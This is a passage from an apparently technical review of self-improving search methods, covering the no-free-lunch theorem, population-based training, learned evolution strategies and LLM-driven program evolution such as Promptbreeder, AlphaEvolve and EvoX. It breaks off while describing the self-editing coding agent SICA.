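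Functions that change during the run are harder. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) discusses experiments in which progress stopped above a critical mutation rate. After 1,000n generations on one such function, a search with a rate of 3/n still had fewer than 80 per cent of the bits correct. A success rule could perform poorly here, because it counts every accepted child as progress.

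### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these gains are for particular functions. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that no search method is better than another on average over all possible functions.

The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. It compares methods by the scores y₁, …, yₘ of the first m different candidates they evaluate, so repeated candidates do not count. For any two methods a and b,

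Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b),

where both sums run over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, every method therefore has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores.

For example, there are four strings of two bits, and 16 functions that assign every string a score of 0 or 1. Whichever string a search tries first, it scores 1 in eight of the 16 functions and 0 in the other eight. In either case, the next string scores 1 in four of the eight functions that remain possible, whichever string the search picks. The first result therefore provides no information about the other strings, and every method finds a 1 within two tries in exactly 12 of the 16 functions.

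A search that changes its own mutation rate, or rewrites its whole strategy, still chooses each candidate from earlier results and perhaps random numbers, so the no free lunch theorem applies to it. Averaged over all functions, it does no better than random guessing without repeats, and any gain on some functions comes with an equal loss on others. Jansen and Wegener's cycling schedule is faster on the problem they built for it but slower by a factor of order log n on many standard problems.

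Self-improvement is still possible under this theorem, because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all functions. For strings of 100 bits, a typical function is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated scores, far too large to write down. Real problems usually have some pattern that a search can exploit, for instance that similar candidates tend to have similar scores. The theorem does not limit how much a search can gain on such problems, and the losses that balance those gains may all fall on functions that nobody will ever need to optimise.

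The theorem also counts only evaluations of new candidates, so a program that rewrites itself to run faster, or to avoid scoring the same candidate twice, can improve on every function.

A search that tries to carry what it has learned from one problem to the next can benefit only if the new problems have something in common with the old ones. If all functions were equally likely and independent of one another, experience with a thousand earlier problems would be useless on the next one.

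## Evolving training settings and learned optimisers, 2017 to today

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects the network's error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of these moves, much as σ sets the size of a mutation. Good schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and then lower it. Researchers call the learning rate and similar settings hyperparameters. Tuning them by trial and error is slow because a single training run can take days or weeks.

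### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to evolve the settings during a single run. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, used several variants. A typical one works like this:

1. Several networks start with different random weights and settings, and train in parallel by gradient descent.
2. After a certain number of steps, the algorithm scores each network. The score can be the measure people care about, such as translation quality, even if gradient descent can't optimise it directly.
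3. Each network in the bottom 20 per cent discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random network in the top 20 per cent.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

Suppose four networks are learning to classify images, and the weakest copies the strongest. One round might go like this:

| Network | Learning rate | Accuracy | Action | Next learning rate |
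|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 52% | continues | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 71% | continues | 0.1 |
| C | 0.02 | 64% | continues | 0.02 |
| D | 0.001 | 45% | copies B, then multiplies the rate by 0.8 | 0.08 |

D starts the next round with B's weights, so its accuracy is 71 per cent instead of 45. If a learning rate of 0.08 works better than 0.1, D overtakes B, and the next network to fall behind copies D. The learning rate can change this way throughout the run, so the result is a schedule rather than a single value.

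This is close to self-adaptation, but gradient descent accounts for most of the improvement in the weights, and mutation changes only the settings. Training a population of 40 networks takes about 40 times as much computation as training one, but no more time if there are enough machines.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with populations of the same size whose networks did not copy one another. In the three game experiments, the comparison networks had randomly chosen settings. In the other two experiments, they used settings or schedules that people had already tuned.

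| Task | Networks | Without copying | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels (human = 100) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games (human = 100) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games (human = 100) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gain in machine translation was small, but the learning-rate schedule that evolved was much like the hand-tuned one. It started low, jumped a thousandfold and then gradually declined. On DeepMind Lab, copying only the weights helped somewhat, but evolving the settings as well worked best. Using the final settings for a whole run worked less well than letting them change.

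### Settings that pay off too soon

Jaderberg and colleagues described their method as greedy. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network immediately, even when a higher rate would lead to a better network later. Networks that keep the higher rate lose the next comparison and copy a network with a lower one, so the rate across the population keeps falling. Selection removed high mutation rates in Avida for much the same reason.

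In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test with about 1.28 million training images. Networks trained with schedules from population-based training classified 71.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76.6 per cent for those trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

Their correction, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group still selects for current accuracy. To score a network in another group, a separate worker copies its weights, trains them with the settings of a greedier group and measures how fast accuracy rises. A network with a high learning rate can therefore score well if its weights improve quickly once the rate drops. The method assumes that, of two equally accurate networks with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

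FIRE PBT reached 76.5 per cent with 50 networks, which practically closed the gap, and 76.0 per cent with 22. However, the 50-network experiment used about 200 TPU core-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips), compared with about 4 for a single network, to match a schedule that people already had. These scores come from new networks that followed the evolved schedules from the start, so the schedules can be reused after the search ends, at least on the same task.

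The bias can also take a long time to appear. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained 32 agents at a time to control simulated robots. After 50 million steps, population-based training roughly matched or beat random search on four of five tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. On a walking task, its score rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 over that period, while random search reached 7,005.

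Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Settings such as the learning rate fall too early, and repeated copying makes the agents too similar to find anything new. Their remedy uses four groups of eight agents, which compare agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The slower groups give high learning rates time to improve results. An agent in a fast group can copy both weights and settings from a slower one, but an agent in a slow group copies only the weights from a faster one, so settings that help only in the short term don't spread to the slower groups. This method scored highest on all five tasks, with 9,545 on the walking task.

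They also ran populations in which every agent kept the same fixed settings and could copy only weights. This still improved results on some tasks, because training involves chance and copying spreads the luckiest agent's progress. On two tasks, ordinary population-based training did better when it copied only weights than when it also evolved the settings. A gain from population-based training is therefore weak evidence that the evolved settings are good, unless it is measured against a population that copies only weights.

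Someone also has to choose how long to train between comparisons. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) note that this interval can strongly affect results and that no earlier variant consistently beats the others. Their version restarts with a longer interval whenever progress stalls, keeping part of what the networks have learned. On eight fairly small image and control tasks, it matched or beat five earlier variants on average. It removes the need to choose the interval for each task but has its own rules for deciding when to restart. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of large populations and describes the original method as heuristic and heavily dependent on details such as population size.

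### From games to language models

Population-based training moved beyond small test problems early. According to Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, it contributed to human-level play in Quake III's Capture the Flag and grandmaster-level play in StarCraft II. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how the Capture the Flag agents evolved both their learning rates and the parameters that relate intermediate rewards to the overall goal. Like Eiben and colleagues' penalty weight, these reward parameters affect how an agent measures its own success. But agents were compared by how well they performed, so an agent could not rank higher simply by giving itself larger rewards.

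Xu and colleagues applied the idea to language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained eight copies of a model at once by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, programming and office-style tasks, and programs checked the answers. Each copy used four Nvidia B200 chips for 66 or 90 hours, so the eight copies together needed about 2,100 or 2,900 chip-hours. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

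Some settings make a training step far slower than others, so the researchers had to adapt the method to compare models after equal running time. Test scores are also noisy, so the algorithm replaces a weak model with a copy of a stronger one only if the weak model is far behind. If the gap is moderate, the algorithm keeps the weaker model's weights and mutates only its settings, which include the choice of reinforcement-learning objective.

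On all four benchmarks, the population's average score was higher than that of eight independent runs with the same computing budget. When the researchers started with poor settings on the puzzles, the independent runs lost their early gains while the population kept improving. The comparison of averages probably overstates the method's advantage, because copying raises the lowest scores, whereas a developer would keep only the best model. The experiment does show that the method works beyond toy problems. But the language models don't choose their own settings, so a better model doesn't improve the search for settings.

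### Evolving an evolution strategy

Population-based training adjusts the settings of an update rule that people wrote. Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, evolved much of the rule itself. Their inner search draws candidates xⱼ from a normal distribution with centre m and a separate step size σ for each coordinate. It scores them and then updates the distribution:

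m′ = (1 − a)m + a Σ wⱼxⱼ

σ′ = (1 − b)σ + b√(Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − m)²)

The weights wⱼ determine how much each candidate counts, while a and b control how fast the distribution changes. Designers normally fix these values by hand. Here, a small neural network calculates wⱼ from each candidate's score, its rank and whether it beats the best score so far. Another part of the network sets a and b for each coordinate. The network usually has fewer than 500 parameters. It treats all coordinates alike, so it can work on problems of any size.

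The outer search used CMA-ES to evolve those parameters. In each of 1,500 generations, it tested 256 versions of the network on 128 problems. Each version ran a complete inner search on every problem, with 50 generations of 16 candidates, and the outer search favoured the versions that found the best solutions. This required about 39 billion evaluations, which was practical because the problems were standard mathematical functions of 2 to 10 variables.

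Lange and colleagues then used the learned strategy to evolve the weights of neural networks for recognising images and controlling simulated robots. These problems had thousands of variables, and the strategy had never trained on anything similar. With the smallest budget, it beat the hand-designed strategies on five of seven tasks, and with larger budgets it was still best on most. Training on a wider range of functions improved its results on the robots. The learned rule is therefore useful for new problems, unlike an evolved step size, though the networks it trained were tiny by modern standards. The rule lacks a full covariance matrix, which limits it on problems where variables must change together, and its control of a and b can fail on runs much longer than those in training.

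The researchers got similar results on the robot tasks when they replaced the network with fixed values of a and b and a short formula for the weights. Under this formula, a candidate a tenth of the way down the ranking gets 91 per cent of the best one's weight, a candidate a quarter of the way down gets 45 per cent, and one in the middle gets almost nothing. People had long used weights that fall with rank, so the search mainly produced a good version of a familiar rule.

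### Using the learned strategy to train another

The outer search was still CMA-ES, which people designed, so Lange and colleagues tried two replacements. One was a learned strategy that they had already trained and kept fixed. The other started with random parameters and trained itself. It used its current update rule to search for better parameters. Whenever it found a higher-scoring version, that version took over the outer search, which restarted around it with wide steps.

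The fixed strategy raised the training score fastest, but the strategies it produced did not work well on the robot tasks. The self-trained strategy and those trained by CMA-ES worked well on them. The researchers suggest that a strategy that must also improve itself is less likely to become too specialised for its training problems. This explanation is a guess based on five runs of each kind.

The experiment shows that a learned strategy can take part in its own training from a random start, but not that improvement speeds up as the strategy gets better. A hand-written rule kept the best version and restarted the search, and this would have made some progress even with a poor update rule. Luke Metz and colleagues had done something similar in 2021 with learned versions of gradient descent, using population-based training to select the better ones.

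Research on learned search rules has continued with *Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization* (2026) and *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025), which extends the approach to algorithms that collect many different good solutions.

### A network that rewrites all its weights

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without a hand-designed outer search by using a network that changes all its own weights. At each step, a layer with weight matrix W takes an input and produces an output, two patterns k and q, and a learning rate b. It then updates itself:

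W′ = W + b[ψ(Wψ(q)) − ψ(Wψ(k))]ψ(k)ᵀ

The function ψ keeps values between −1 and 1. The update moves the layer's response to k towards its response to q. Because W also produces k, q and b, each change to W affects how the layer will change itself later. (In the full version, different parts of W have different learning rates.)

A network that rewrites itself at random will usually get worse, so selection is still necessary. The algorithm stores many versions of the network and runs the better ones more often. Each chosen version runs for 1,000 steps, changing itself as it goes, and the algorithm stores the result as a new version. Versions differ because the network's actions and surroundings involve chance, not because an outside rule mutates the weights.

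Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested a network with three layers of 32 units. In the first test, it had to choose between two options, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. It learned to pick the better option after about 40 rounds of self-modification, but hill climbing with random changes did equally well. In the second, it had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. In the third, the better of two options changed at random times, and the network learned to switch, provided it could observe its rewards.

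Kirsch and Schmidhuber interpret the pole-balancing result as a sign that selection had favoured better ways of self-modifying. That is possible, but the network's changes may have been more useful than random noise from the beginning. Comparing early and late self-modifications from the same starting weights would help separate these explanations. People also designed the network's structure and the rule that allocates running time, so a fixed top level remains, although it does much less. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that rule is a simple meta-optimiser.

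### Selecting every level at once

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, showed that ordinary selection can sometimes improve many levels without a separate search for each. Their candidates are short lists of numbers. The first, x₀, is the fitness. In each generation, every number grows by the value of the next one, plus random noise:

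xᵢ′ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + noise

The last number changes only by noise. Without noise, a candidate (10, 2, 1) becomes (12, 3, 1), then (15, 4, 1), then (19, 5, 1). The second number acts like a speed and the third like an acceleration.

Lu and colleagues proved that selection favours higher values at every level only if more than one candidate survives each generation. Suppose two candidates differ only in x₂. The difference takes two generations to affect fitness. With a single survivor per generation, the whole population descends from one of the two candidates by then, so selection can't act on the difference. With two or more survivors, both family lines can last long enough for selection to favour the better x₂.

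In simulations with 2,048 candidates and two survivors, each added level made fitness grow faster. With n levels above x₀, fitness rose roughly as the n-th power of time. When the last number was also added to itself, doubling each generation, fitness grew exponentially.

The researchers also tested whether extra levels help predict a changing value. This time a candidate's fitness depended on how close x₀ was to the current value of a function. In each generation, 1,024 of the 16,384 candidates survived. The table shows the average error over 4,096 generations.

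| Function to predict | One extra level | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Three levels worked best on the two functions whose rate of change varies most. On a straight line, one level is enough to represent the constant speed, and each further level mostly adds noise, so the error was about 135 times higher with three levels than with one. The researchers also chose the amount of noise for each experiment themselves instead of letting it evolve.

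The proof is consistent with the results from Avida. In Lu and colleagues' setting, a higher x₁ directly raises the fitness of the next generation, whereas a high mutation rate in Avida helped only much later.

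## Language models as mutation operators and the evolution of search strategies, 2023 to 2026

Random changes almost always break long programs, as Lenat found with EURISKO. A language model can instead read a program along with its score and error messages, and write a new version that takes them into account. It can also suggest a known algorithm from its training data, which random mutation would be very unlikely to produce.

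Using a language model also lets the search adjust more than numbers such as a mutation rate or step size. The model's mutations depend on text, such as the instructions in its prompt, and on code, such as the program that chooses which earlier candidates to include in the prompt. A language model can rewrite both. In the systems below, the model is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while the system around it improves.

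### Promptbreeder: evolving the instruction to mutate

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a language model answers. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved prompts for PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. Each candidate typically has two task prompts, which the model receives one after the other with every question, and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting them.

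If P is a task prompt and M is the mutation prompt, the new task prompt is

P′ = LLM(M + P),

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text and LLM is the language model's reply. The mutation prompt can change in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

H is a fixed instruction to summarise and improve whatever follows it.

On a set of school maths problems, one cycle might go like this:

1. Promptbreeder picks two candidates and scores each on 100 training questions. One gets 61 right and the other 54.
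2. It copies the winner. The winner's task prompt is to solve the problem and give the answer as a number, and its mutation prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt."
3. The language model receives H and this mutation prompt, and returns a new one: "Rewrite the prompt so that it includes a useful hint."
4. The language model applies the new mutation prompt to the task prompt and returns "Write down what each number stands for, then solve the problem."
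5. The copy, with both new prompts, replaces the loser.

Only some cycles include step 3, because Promptbreeder chooses at random among nine operators and two of them change the mutation prompt. Other operators write a task prompt from scratch, extend a list of existing prompts, or work backwards from a correct solution to an instruction that could have produced it.

This is self-adaptation with text in place of numbers. As with Schwefel's step sizes, the mutation prompt changes before the solution does. Selection is also noisy. If the two candidates are tested on different questions, equally good prompts will score at least 7 points apart about a third of the time.

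Promptbreeder, run with 50 candidates for 20 to 30 generations, reached 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. A strong hand-written prompt scored 60.5 per cent, and OPRO, a system that uses a single fixed mutation prompt, scored 80.2 per cent. The evolved prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate speech recognition test, evolved prompts scored 89 per cent and a simple hand-written one scored 80 per cent.

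Fernando and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time in smaller runs, with 10 candidates and 200 evaluations. Removing the evolution of mutation prompts usually made results worse. But the largest loss came from removing the initial step, in which the language model rewrites the problem description into a varied set of task prompts, so much of the benefit came from a good starting population.

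Another test repeated the hate speech task with only "Solve the Problem" as the description. The full system scored 81.6 per cent, but only 64.6 without the operator that works backwards from correct solutions. Removing the varied starting prompts, the varied starting mutation prompts and the evolution of mutation prompts together lowered the score to 68.7 per cent, and restoring only the evolution of mutation prompts raised it to 70.4. Evolving the mutation prompts therefore seems to help, but less than giving the language model examples of correct reasoning.

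Promptbreeder still has a fixed top level because the instruction H never changes. Edmonds's system likewise used ten fixed operators to vary its evolving operators. Fernando and colleagues also note that Promptbreeder changes the content of the prompts but not the procedure that combines them.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs each candidate and returns its scores. The system then repeatedly picks an earlier program from a database and prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to change it, including other programs and their scores in the prompt. The evaluator scores each result, and the system adds promising programs to the database. The database is based partly on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate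 in each of many categories so that the population does not fill up with one type of solution.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. A language model suggests instructions, which the system keeps in a separate database and evolves alongside the programs. The system does not change the evaluator, which the user writes.

People can also influence the results by what they tell the system. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, note that AlphaEvolve's developers occasionally put their own ideas into the code, which helped it find better matrix multiplication algorithms. In a later study of 67 mathematical problems, mentioning a relevant theorem sometimes led to a new result when the search would otherwise have got stuck.

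Google used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. According to Google DeepMind, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average, and it simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. It also sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. By these figures, the routine had taken up about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

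AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a loop in which an AI system helps to make its successor. But every round depends on human engineers. They chose which code to speed up, wrote the evaluator, and put the result into Gemini's training software. A new Gemini model then has to be trained and built into AlphaEvolve before the next round can benefit. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that a round takes months. The gains also make training cheaper and faster, which improves the next model only if the developers spend the saving on more training. A further 1 per cent gain in every round would total about 10 per cent after ten rounds.

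### How EvoX rewrites its search strategy

AlphaEvolve and similar systems keep most of their search strategy fixed. *CreativeBench* (2026), for example, describes runs of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, in which the default settings stayed the same for up to 10,000 iterations. These settings include an exploitation ratio of 0.7, an exploration ratio of 0.2, and five subpopulations that exchange programs every 50 generations.

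EvoX, released in February 2026, changes its search strategy during the run (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It has two loops. In the inner loop, the current strategy determines which program to build on, which other programs to show as inspiration, and what kind of change to request. The request can be for a small refinement, a structural redesign or a change of any kind. A language model then writes a new program, the evaluator scores it, and the program joins the population.

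EvoX's outer loop checks progress each time the search has used another 10 per cent of its total evaluation budget. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy as code. Its prompt includes the problem, some earlier strategies, and statistics about the population, such as the spread of scores and how often the search has reused the same parents. EvoX checks that the new code is valid before using it, and keeps the existing population of solutions when the strategy changes.

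The outer loop also scores each strategy by the progress made while it was in use:

J = (end − start) · ln(1 + start)/√W.

Start and end are the best scores at the beginning and end of the window. If a strategy starts with a best score of 0.530 and raises it by 0.119 in a window of 10, J is 0.119 × 0.425/3.16, or about 0.016. EvoX usually builds new strategies on earlier ones with a high J, but it does not use J to decide when to change strategy.

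The logarithm is meant to give more credit for gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to achieve, but its effect is small in this range. A later gain of 0.022 from about 0.72 has a J of only 0.004 because the gain is less than a fifth as big, even though the logarithm is 28 per cent larger. If the starting score is zero, J is zero however large the gain.

A short window also leaves out progress that comes later, much like the comparisons in population-based training. In one run on packing circles into a square, random sampling raised the score by 0.59. A later strategy added only 0.003, but it led to the first programs that moved all the circles at once with a standard optimisation method, and later refinements built on those programs. The formula still gives random sampling a J dozens of times higher than that of the later strategy.

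### One run, five strategies

Liu and colleagues follow one run in detail, in which the task was to write a program that filters noise out of a changing signal. Each program's score combined four goals: staying close to the true signal, producing a smooth output, reacting quickly and avoiding false changes of direction. These goals conflict, since heavier smoothing usually makes a filter slower to react.

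The run started at 0.499 and used five strategies in 100 iterations.

| From about iteration | Programs to build on | Change requested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chosen at random | any | 0.03 |
| 20 | the best so far | any | 0.01 |
| 40 | from different score levels, and the best on each goal | structural | 0.12 |
| 60 | those the search had rarely used | structural | 0.06 |
| 90 | high scorers | refinement | 0.03 |

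The first two strategies produced only variations on simple moving averages. The third prompted the language model with programs that had different strengths, such as one that smoothed well and one that reacted quickly. This led to filters that combined two methods more advanced than moving averages, and to the gain of 0.119 used in the calculation above. When progress slowed again, many recent programs had similar scores, so the next strategy used neglected programs and prompted the model to make bigger changes. By iteration 90, big changes mostly made programs worse, and the last strategy prompted the model to make small ones.

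The final score was 0.743, which Liu and colleagues report as 34.1 per cent higher than the score of a search that kept the random strategy throughout. Over three runs with the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, EvoX averaged 0.735 and the random strategy averaged 0.553.

The run shows that changing strategy is useful, but it is less clear that the strategies evolved in any strong sense. With 100 iterations and a window of 10, the outer loop can try about ten strategies at most, which is too few for selection to have much effect. Grefenstette's outer algorithm could test a thousand settings. Refining the best candidate, sampling from different score levels and favouring neglected options are all familiar methods, so GPT-5's contribution probably came more from its training than from the results of the run. A useful comparison would be a system that rotates through a few prewritten strategies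 whenever progress stalls.

Much of EvoX also stays fixed. People set the window, the threshold, the formula for J, the three kinds of change, and the evaluator. The model that writes the strategies and its prompt template do not change, and the prompt forbids strategies from altering the scores. Each run starts again from random sampling, so strategies do not carry over from one problem to the next. Because J measures progress on the problem, EvoX does not select for strategies that help it write better strategies.

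### How much EvoX gained

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks. Eight were mathematical problems (including the signal filter), six were about running computer systems efficiently, ten came from optimisation contests, and 172 came from Frontier-CS, a collection of open-ended programming problems. They mainly compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, three systems that keep most of their strategy fixed. Each had 100 iterations per task. On the mathematical and systems tasks, the researchers ran every system three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro.

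EvoX had the best median score on Frontier-CS, 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the next best system. On the optimisation contests, it averaged 1,958 points, only slightly ahead of ShinkaEvolve's 1,915. It had or tied for the best average of the four systems on five of the eight mathematical tasks with GPT-5 and seven with Gemini. It led on all six systems tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini.

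An appendix also gives results for keeping EvoX's initial random strategy for the whole run, averaged over three runs on each of seven tasks. This comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of changing the strategy.

| Task and model | Random strategy | Best of the three other systems | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal filter, Gemini | 0.553 | 0.617 | 0.735 |
| Heilbronn triangle, Gemini | 0.0318 | 0.0351 | 0.0359 |
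| Placing models on GPUs, GPT-5 | 26.23 | 26.26 | 27.67 |
| Transaction scheduling, GPT-5 | 4,124 | 4,090 | 4,292 |
| Telemetry repair, Gemini | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| LLM-SQL, Gemini | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.728 |
| Cloud transfer cost, GPT-5 (lower is better) | 659 | 690 | 662 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible.

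Random choice did surprisingly well, with an average at least as good as those of all three other systems in 7 of the 12 combinations of systems task and language model. Beating those systems is therefore weak evidence that evolving the strategy helps. EvoX also beat the random strategy in 26 of 28 combinations across the mathematical and systems tasks, which is much better evidence. Its lead was 33 per cent on the signal filter with Gemini but under 2 per cent in 11 of those 26 combinations, though on some mathematical problems even a tiny gain can set a record.

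Some of EvoX's reported leads are uncertain. For the signal filter with GPT-5, the main table gives EvoX the best average, 0.711, but the appendix gives it 0.658, below GEPA's 0.689. On circle packing, Liu and colleagues list 2.636 for EvoX and 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's result as 2.63586, so most of that difference appears to come from rounding.

Runs with the same number of iterations can also differ in cost, because prompts vary in length and EvoX makes extra calls to GPT-5 to write strategies. Liu and colleagues compared costs on the Heilbronn problem. EvoX and GEPA each passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. GEPA then stopped improving at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single problem.

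### What AlgoEvolve and CoCoEvolve let change

*AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026) uses historical market data to evolve programs that trade shares. In the inner loop, a language model receives the two best and two worst programs from the previous generation and is prompted to write improved versions. An outer loop evolves this prompt, whose four parts cover how boldly to change the code, what to focus on, what to avoid and how to analyse earlier results.

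The outer loop scores each prompt by running a complete inner search with it, as Grefenstette's meta-genetic algorithm did with its settings. A second, stronger language model then reads a report on how the search went and rewrites one part of the prompt. If progress stalled, for example, it might add an instruction to make bolder changes. Good prompts can also exchange parts. Evolved prompts are kept after the inner search that tested them, so the next search starts from a better prompt. EvoX does not carry its strategies over between runs in this way. A separate prompt with the technical rules stays fixed, as does the scoring formula, which combines total return with consistency across different shares.

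Sharma and Shroff report that evolved prompts consistently beat the original human-written ones and reduced the number of programs that never traded. They also report an extremely high Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 5.60. The inner loop selects programs on one period of data, and the outer loop selects prompts by how those programs perform on a later period. The later period is therefore not an independent test of the prompts, so the ratio is convincing only if it comes from data that neither loop used.

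CoCoEvolve, from the data company Snowflake, gives the language model more freedom and leaves less to the outer loop. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) replace the single request for a mutation with a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and use tools. Before proposing a change, the agent can look up any earlier candidate, find which edit added or removed a particular ability, and test its ideas on the system it is improving.

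In one case, the candidate was an agent that answers questions about payment fees. The coding agent compared an earlier program with the documentation and worked out that all matching fees should be added together. It tested this on live data before making the change, and correct answers rose from 28 to 95 out of 300. A mutation based only on its parent's failures made no progress.

CoCoEvolve's coding agent reads a list of recent strategies and their results, then decides, without a stagnation threshold, whether to continue, try something new or go back to undirected changes. Selection does not act on these decisions directly, so the search strategy depends on the language model's choices and does not evolve as a separate candidate. By default, a MAP-Elites rule chooses the parents, and people provide the evaluator.

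On hard held-out questions about payment fees, CoCoEvolve's best agent answered 92.8 per cent correctly, compared with 78.4 for Meta-Harness, which can also interact with its surroundings, and 30.4 for GEPA. The gap between Meta-Harness and GEPA suggests that much of the gain comes from being able to test changes. On mathematical and systems tasks, Yoo and colleagues claim only that CoCoEvolve is competitive. Snowflake also supplies the coding agent, and the benchmark score was still awaiting outside validation when the company's researchers submitted the paper.

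Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a smaller change in *SEAEVO*, leaving parent selection and the evaluator of existing systems as they are. They add a written description of the approach behind each program, group similar approaches and tell the language model which ones seem exhausted. They report an average relative improvement of 20.6 per cent on four systems tasks. Better information in the prompt can therefore produce gains like those EvoX attributes to a better search strategy.

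### Whether simple sampling does as well

The developers of these systems ran the comparisons themselves. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve and AIDE, a system for machine-learning competitions, but not EvoX. They compared both systems with two very simple methods. Plain sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, then includes a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the prompt for the next batch. Neither method uses scores to choose what goes into the prompt.

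In each test, all methods had the same limit on money, programs or time. The table shows how often the simple methods matched or beat the more complex system.

| Test | Limit per task | Compared with | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
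| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive, so chance may have affected individual results. The overall pattern still suggests that a carefully designed search strategy is not essential, which is consistent with EvoX's appendix, where random choice performed well.

ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing depended on its prompt. It found the best known result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Comparisons between systems with different prompts can therefore be misleading.

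How people set up the problem had an even larger effect. On one problem about a mathematical inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow more kinds of solution. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

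EvoX's lead over its own random strategy is the best evidence that evolving the search strategy helps. Choosing the right programs to combine can make a large difference on tasks with conflicting goals, such as the signal filter. But in EvoX, AlgoEvolve and CoCoEvolve, people still define the problem and write the evaluator, and a better search strategy cannot produce the gain that came from restating the inequality.

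## Agents that rewrite the code that improves them, 2025 to 2026

EvoX can replace its search strategy during a run, but the program that requests a new strategy never changes. In 2025, two research groups built coding agents that edit their own code, so each version writes the next. These agents rewrite their scaffold, which is the code around the language model, including the prompts, the tools for reading and editing files, and the rules for handling failures. The language model itself stays frozen.

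### One agent that edits itself

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, is the simpler of the two. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, contrast it with ADAS, an earlier system in which a fixed meta agent (the part that proposes changes) writes other agents but never changes itself. In SICA, a single agent solves the problems and makes the changes. One iteration goes like this:

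1. SICA tests the newest agent on several programming benchmarks and stores its code and results in an archive.
2. It takes the agent with the best overall score so far.
3. That agent looks through the archive, picks an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
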